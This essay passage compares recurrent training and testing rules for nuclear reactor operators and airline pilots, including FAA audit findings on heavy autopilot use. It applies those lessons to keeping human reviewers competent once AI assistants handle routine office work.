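Besides working their shifts, operators must pass an operating test every year and a written examination as part of a retraining programme that repeats at least every two years. In the programme, they rehearse events they may never meet in ordinary work. They practise for a loss of coolant and a loss of electrical power every year, and for the failure of an automatic control system every two years, usually on a simulator if the plant can't safely stage the event. Operators who fail may need more training before they go back to work. The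 plant must keep the examination papers and test results, which gives it a record of operators' performance over time that few offices have for their staff.

The American rule for airline pilots is narrower. eCFR's *Pilot qualification* requires a pilot to have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days, in the air or in an approved simulator. A pilot who has not done so must make three more under a check pilot's supervision, including a take-off with a simulated engine failure. The rule doesn't specify how much the pilot must fly by hand.

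In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to give pilots more opportunities to fly manually. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), by the U.S. Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, reported that the FAA had no way to determine how often pilots did so. FAA officials estimated that automation was in use for 90% of flying time, but nobody had analysed data from across the industry. Of the nine airlines that the auditors visited, two analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. Two discouraged manual flying in normal conditions, and one of these allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, where its managers said their pilots rarely flew.

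The tests had a similar weakness, because the FAA let pilots use some automation in them. A pilot who conducted evaluations for the agency told the auditors that most candidates "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" to avoid making a graded mistake. An office could easily make the same error by testing its analysts on computers that still have an AI assistant installed.

Researchers know little about whether such rules work. Every licensed operator and airline pilot in the country has to follow them, so there is no similar group to compare them with. The best support is indirect. Recent flying practice predicts how well pilots fly by hand, and a 2011 review of medical training that Gan and Gan cite found that deliberate practice on simulators beat traditional clinical training for specific skills. Neither result shows that seven shifts a quarter is the right minimum for a reactor operator.

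Some evidence suggests that counting events is not enough. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General describes a 2010 study in which 30 experienced airline pilots flew manoeuvres using only basic instruments. They needed an average of 4 out of 5 to meet the FAA's standard, but averaged between 2.4 and 3.2, depending on the manoeuvre. If they were flying regularly for airlines at the time, they would have had to meet the three-landings rule, and four-fifths of them said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. The study had no earlier scores for the same pilots, so it can't show that they had once been better.

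Rehearsal may also fail to prepare people for real events if they know what is coming. The auditors cite a 2013 NASA study that gave pilots emergencies both in the predictable form airlines use for training and with less warning. It found that what pilots learn from the predictable version may not carry over well to real flights. That is a reason to plant errors in office work without telling reviewers the day or the documents.

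Gan and Gan suggest that organisations borrow three elements of the reactor rules: a minimum amount of unassisted checking, a regular unassisted test and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base the minimum on how many errors people must be able to catch, not on hours. The European Union's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign human oversight to competent people but, as Gan and Gan point out, it does not specify how those people should stay competent once AI does the routine work.

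The FAA had meanwhile written a rule that would require pilots to practise manual departures and arrivals in simulators from 2019 and to be tested on both. The agency could have used the rule to find out whether required practice improves skill. But when the auditors reported, it was not tracking which training exercises pilots flew by hand, so it had no baseline for judging the rule.
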